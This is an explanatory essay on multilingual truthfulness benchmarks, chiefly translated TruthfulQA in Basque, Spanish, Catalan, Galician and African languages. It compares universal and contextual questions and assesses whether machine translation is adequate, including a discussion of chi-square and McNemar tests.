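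Bayes and colleagues found larger gaps in the six African languages they tested. The models chose from four options, so guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in the African languages, averaging 69.3%, compared with 82.5% in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.4% in English to 57.7% in the African languages, and GPT-4 fell from 81.9% to 45.4%.

Four of their models were also in the HiTZ study, though the scoring methods differ. The table shows how many points each one lost compared with English:

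| Instruct model | Basque, written answers | African average, no examples | African average, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.9 | 30.1 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.8 | 30.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.3 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 27.6 | 30.4 |

Gemma's advantage in Basque mostly disappears in the African languages, so it may not reflect a general strength in languages with little text. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest gap when given no examples, but only because its score could not fall much further. It averaged 32.3% in the African languages, not far above guessing.

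Five worked examples raised scores substantially in some languages. Gemma 2 27B rose from 49.2% to 72.8% in Swahili. Such a large improvement suggests that part of the original gap came from difficulty with the task's format rather than from misconceptions.

Bayes and colleagues also tested the models on easy school science questions, which serve as a control. Gemma 2 27B scored 95% on these in English and averaged 42.9% in the African languages, an even larger drop than on TruthfulQA. Its low truthfulness in the African languages probably comes more from understanding them poorly than from misconceptions. By contrast, o1-preview dropped more on TruthfulQA (13 points) than on science (7 points). A similar control in Basque would help show how much of the HiTZ gap is specific to truthfulness.

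### Newer models

There is some evidence from 2026 on similar tests, but little on languages comparable to Basque. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, gave three models 100 multiple-choice questions from a translated TruthfulQA in six languages, all of which have plenty of text. GPT 5.4 mini scored 79% in English, 77% in Spanish, and between 73% and 80% in French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The margins of error are about 8 points, so these scores show no clear gap between languages. Llama 3.1 8B's scores varied much more, from 57% in Russian to 37% in Japanese.

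*HealMed* (2026) included lower-resource languages, but it tested medical knowledge rather than misconceptions. The proprietary models averaged 79% to 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or specialized medical model averaged more than 60%. The best open model, Qwen3-32B-thinking, scored 21.7 points lower in these languages than in the higher-resource ones. Scores also varied far more between models in Zulu, where the middle half spanned 44.4 points, than in English, where it spanned 8.5.

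Nobody appears to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on the HiTZ questions. GPT-5 scored equally well in English and Filipino, so a small gap between English and Basque is plausible for these models. However, GPT-5's scores came from choosing between two answers, which is easier than writing a truthful one.

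## Which questions to ask, and whether machine translation is enough

All of these scores come from questions first written in English, many of them about the United States. Two research groups in Spain disagree about whether such questions belong in a multilingual test. The *VeritasQA* team kept only universal questions, whose true answers don't depend on place or date. Calvo Figueras and colleagues argue that a truthfulness test also needs contextual questions, whose true answers depend on country, culture or date.

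### The case for universal questions

*VeritasQA* screened questions by whether someone would need to have lived in a particular country to know the answer. A question about what the Earth's core is made of passes this test, but one about what an American supermarket chain is does not. A model trained only on African languages would have little about the chain in its training text, so its answer would reflect that text more than its truthfulness.

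Their other reason is that contextual answers go out of date. One of TruthfulQA's reference answers, about a country's membership of an international body, became false in March 2022, the year after the benchmark appeared. For languages with little funding, translating answers that will soon need correcting is a poor use of money.

The team kept 288 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, some of them after editing, and wrote 65 more. They took some of the new questions from lists of misconceptions in six language editions of Wikipedia, including Arabic, Finnish and Indonesian, and left out any misconception particular to one place. To check that the reference answers made sense to people from other cultures, they gave two multiple-choice tests of 50 questions to a Japanese and a South African researcher. Both chose the right answer on 96% of the first test and found all the right answers on 94% of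 the second. The check was small and only in English, but it suggests the answers make sense across cultures.

The drawback is that *VeritasQA* can't show whether a model repeats falsehoods about, say, Spanish employment law. The team accept this and say that testing country-specific topics such as law is also important.

### The case for contextual questions

Calvo Figueras and colleagues give two reasons for keeping contextual questions. People often ask models about local and current matters, so a test without such questions doesn't reflect ordinary use. Models also already do so well on universal questions that a test made only of these would soon be too easy.

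The evidence comes from comparing the 288 TruthfulQA questions that *VeritasQA* kept with the 529 it dropped. All the instruct models were more truthful on the 288 in every language, and some scored close to 90%.

That is a real difference, but the other 529 questions may not stay difficult for long either. Gemma 2 27B instruct had the highest overall score in English, 84.0%. If it was truthful on 90% of the universal questions, it was truthful on about 81% of the rest. According to *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to human performance on the binary version of TruthfulQA, which keeps most of the contextual questions. GPT-5 later scored 97.7% on that version. Keeping contextual questions delays the problem, but only new questions would solve it, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues call for regular updates.

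How easy the universal questions look also depends on the scoring. *VeritasQA* used MC2, the multiple-choice score, and its best model, Gemma 2 9B instruct, averaged 59.6 across English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician. The same model averaged 59.9 in those languages on the full HiTZ set. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and *VeritasQA* has new and edited items, but it gives no sign that models have nearly solved *VeritasQA* under MC2.

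(Larger models did better in most cases on *VeritasQA* too, though often by a small margin, so its results don't really conflict with the HiTZ finding on size.)

### Why the contextual questions are harder

The same difference between the two kinds of question appears in English, where no translation was involved, so the contextual ones must be harder for some other reason.

To learn how languages differ, we need to know whether the gap between them is wider on contextual questions than on universal ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on universal questions and 80% on contextual ones in English, and 70% and 60% in Basque. The contextual questions are harder, but Basque is 20 points behind on both kinds, so they add nothing to the comparison. If the model scored only 45% on the contextual questions in Basque, the gap on those questions would be 35 points, and the difference would need explaining.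 Calvo Figueras and colleagues don't report how the gap changes between the two kinds of question, but it should be easy to calculate because HiTZ has released the script that separates them.

The split is also less precise than it sounds. The script classifies a question as local if it isn't on the *VeritasQA* list, but the *VeritasQA* team also dropped questions for other reasons. They removed some because they couldn't find conclusive scientific evidence for the answer. They also removed a whole category of trick questions that describe one person in a way that suggests somebody more famous. Those questions concern people and places known mainly in English-speaking countries, but a model may fail them because of the trick.

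Outdated reference answers could also lower the contextual scores. The judge was trained on TruthfulQA's original reference answers, so it might mark a correct, current answer as untruthful. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

A larger study of a different benchmark shows that a simple split can be misleading. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 people label 2,850 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They found that 28% of the labeled questions required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, most of it Western.

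Models scored higher on these culturally sensitive questions than on the others, the opposite of the HiTZ result. Singh and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since the sensitive questions came mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while the others included more medicine and science. On a smaller version with equal numbers of each kind, the models did worse on the sensitive questions. TruthfulQA's 38 categories are also unlikely to be spread evenly between universal and contextual questions, so subject matter may explain part of the HiTZ difference.

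*Global MMLU* also reports something closer to the missing figure. For the seven open models tested on the balanced version, the standard deviation of a model's scores across languages averaged 10.4 points on culturally sensitive questions and 7.7 on the others. Scores seem to vary more across languages when a question depends on culture. It is reasonable to expect the same of TruthfulQA, although its questions target misconceptions, unlike the exam questions in *Global MMLU*.

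Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores for universal and contextual questions separately. That would settle much of the disagreement between the two Spanish groups, because anyone who wanted only the universal score could use it without the contextual questions being removed for everyone else.

### Local questions

Even if contextual questions do widen the gap, a question about American law may still be a poor test for Basque speakers. Calvo Figueras and colleagues say that benchmarks need "region-specific contextual knowledge", but most of their contextual questions are about the United States. Their argument supports writing Basque questions more than it supports translating American ones.

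In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tried the local approach on factual knowledge. For each of 31 languages, they took popular Wikipedia pages in that language, discarded globally familiar topics, and had native speakers write 500 questions with short answers. They then had translators put the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. This let them compare local questions with translated ones and ask the same local question in two languages.

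The choice of questions did not change the ranking of the 11 models tested, but it greatly changed the scores for particular languages. For some languages, a model's scores on local questions and on translated English ones differed by as much as 22 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions are adequate for comparing models on average, but not for measuring a model's performance in a given language. This limitation matters for the HiTZ study because its main question is about languages.

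Local questions are still hard to compare between languages. Tagalog had the second-highest average of all 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex.

The English translations avoid this problem because they keep the question fixed while the language changes. The three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher on average when asked local questions in the local language than in English. Of the questions each of these models answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered fewer than half correctly in both. Apparently, much of the information a model can retrieve in one language is hard for it to retrieve in another.

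If misconceptions are like facts in this respect, some of the falsehoods a model learned from Basque text will appear only when people ask about Basque matters in Basque. A translation of TruthfulQA would miss them. A team could instead collect misconceptions common in the Basque Country, write questions about them in Basque, and translate those into the other four languages. The dataset would still be parallel, but not every question would have started in English.

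### The machine translation experiment

Adding languages and questions would require more translation, so it matters whether a machine can translate them well enough. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, translate all of TruthfulQA into the same four languages. Its instructions were mostly to keep the format intact and leave proper nouns unchanged. They didn't include the professional translators' rules for proverbs and supposed acronyms.

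The team first measured how similar the machine translation was to the professional one. BLEU, the best-known measure, counts how many of the machine's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A score of 100 means the two are identical. The team then ran the six instruct models on the machine-translated questions and had the judge label their answers:

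| | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to professional translation (BLEU) | 50.9 | 44.1 | 60.0 | 29.9 |
| Similarity to professional translation (chrF++) | 72.0 | 68.4 | 78.0 | 65.5 |
| Truthful answers, machine translation (%) | 71.3 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Truthful answers, professional translation (%) | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |

BLEU is a harsh measure for an agglutinative language like Basque, which scores poorly on it. If the two translations use the same Basque word with different endings, BLEU counts the whole word as wrong. The second measure, chrF++, also compares sequences of letters, so it gives partial credit. Basque is 12.5 points behind Galician on chrF++ and 30.1 points behind on BLEU. Neither measure distinguishes a mistake from a good translation that uses other words.

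No language's average truthfulness score changed by more than 1 point, and the largest change for any single model was 2.8 points, for Llama 3 8B in Catalan. The models' ranking by average score across the four languages also stayed the same. Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that good machine translation is enough to make datasets of this kind.

### Does it show that machine translation is enough?

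In each comparison, about 100 of the 817 questions (12%) got a different verdict depending on the translation. The averages stayed similar because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The researchers read through these cases and found no pattern. Often a synonym was enough to trigger an untruthful answer.

We can't attribute all the changed verdicts to machine translation. Two professional translators would also choose different synonyms, and the judge makes mistakes that a small change in an answer could reverse. Without a second professional translation to compare with, we don't know how many verdicts would have changed anyway. The experiment does show that a verdict on one question in one translation is weak evidence of what a model believes, or of how it would answer if the question were worded slightly differently.

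The team compared the totals with a chi-square test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.78, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so they found no significant difference. But this test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, even though both come from the same questions. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the verdicts that changed, so it is better at detecting small differences.

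Llama 3.1 70B in Basque shows how much this can matter. It scored 49.8% with the professional translation and 52.5% with the machine one, a difference of 22 questions. A chi-square test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.28. Now suppose that 100 of this model's verdicts changed, which is the average. Then 61 must have become truthful and 39 untruthful, and McNemar's test gives:

(61 − 39)² ÷ (61 + 39) = 4.84, or a p-value of about 0.03

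That would count as significant, but it is weak evidence against machine translation. On the same assumption, only 2 of the 24 combinations of model and language would have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

The more basic problem is that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. To show that two translations are equivalent, researchers need to decide how large a difference they could tolerate and then rule out anything larger. With 100 changed verdicts, the margin of error on the difference for one model is about 2.4 points. So machine translation seems safe for studying a gap as large as the 21 points between English and Basque, but less safe for claiming that one model is 2 points more truthful than another.

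The experiment also tested the translation of the questions much more than that of the reference answers. The judge reads a question and a model's answer, so a badly translated reference answer wouldn't affect the score. Such an error would affect MC2, but the team report no MC2 scores for the machine translation.

*MultiLoKo* reports less favourable results for machine translation. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared human translations with Google Translate's, and every model's average score was lower on the machine translations, by up to 5.8 points. In individual languages, some models' scores fell by more than 20 points. The ranking of models barely changed. The researchers suspect that poor translations made some questions unanswerable. The difference from the HiTZ result may be due to the translation system, the wider range of languages, or the scoring, which required an exact match with a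 reference answer.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues also caution that a translation model as good as the one they used may not exist for every language, and that their result may not extend to texts more complex than TruthfulQA's. The first caveat is serious because the languages that machines translate badly are often the ones that lack benchmarks. The *VeritasQA* team recommends professional translators, and careful human revision of any machine-translated draft. Their dataset is small enough to make this affordable, at about 20,000 words in the English version.

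### Limits of coverage, date and place

Calvo Figueras and colleagues acknowledge that four languages of the Iberian Peninsula and English are a small sample of the world's languages. They see machine translation as a cheap way to add more. They say that automatic judges still miss subtleties that people catch, and that this may matter more as models improve.

They also list as limitations that the dataset is static and lacks local knowledge. They think a benchmark must draw on local contexts and be updated continuously to help stop falsehoods from spreading. Machine translation could make the updates cheaper, but someone would still have to find out what people in Bilbao or Santiago commonly get wrong.
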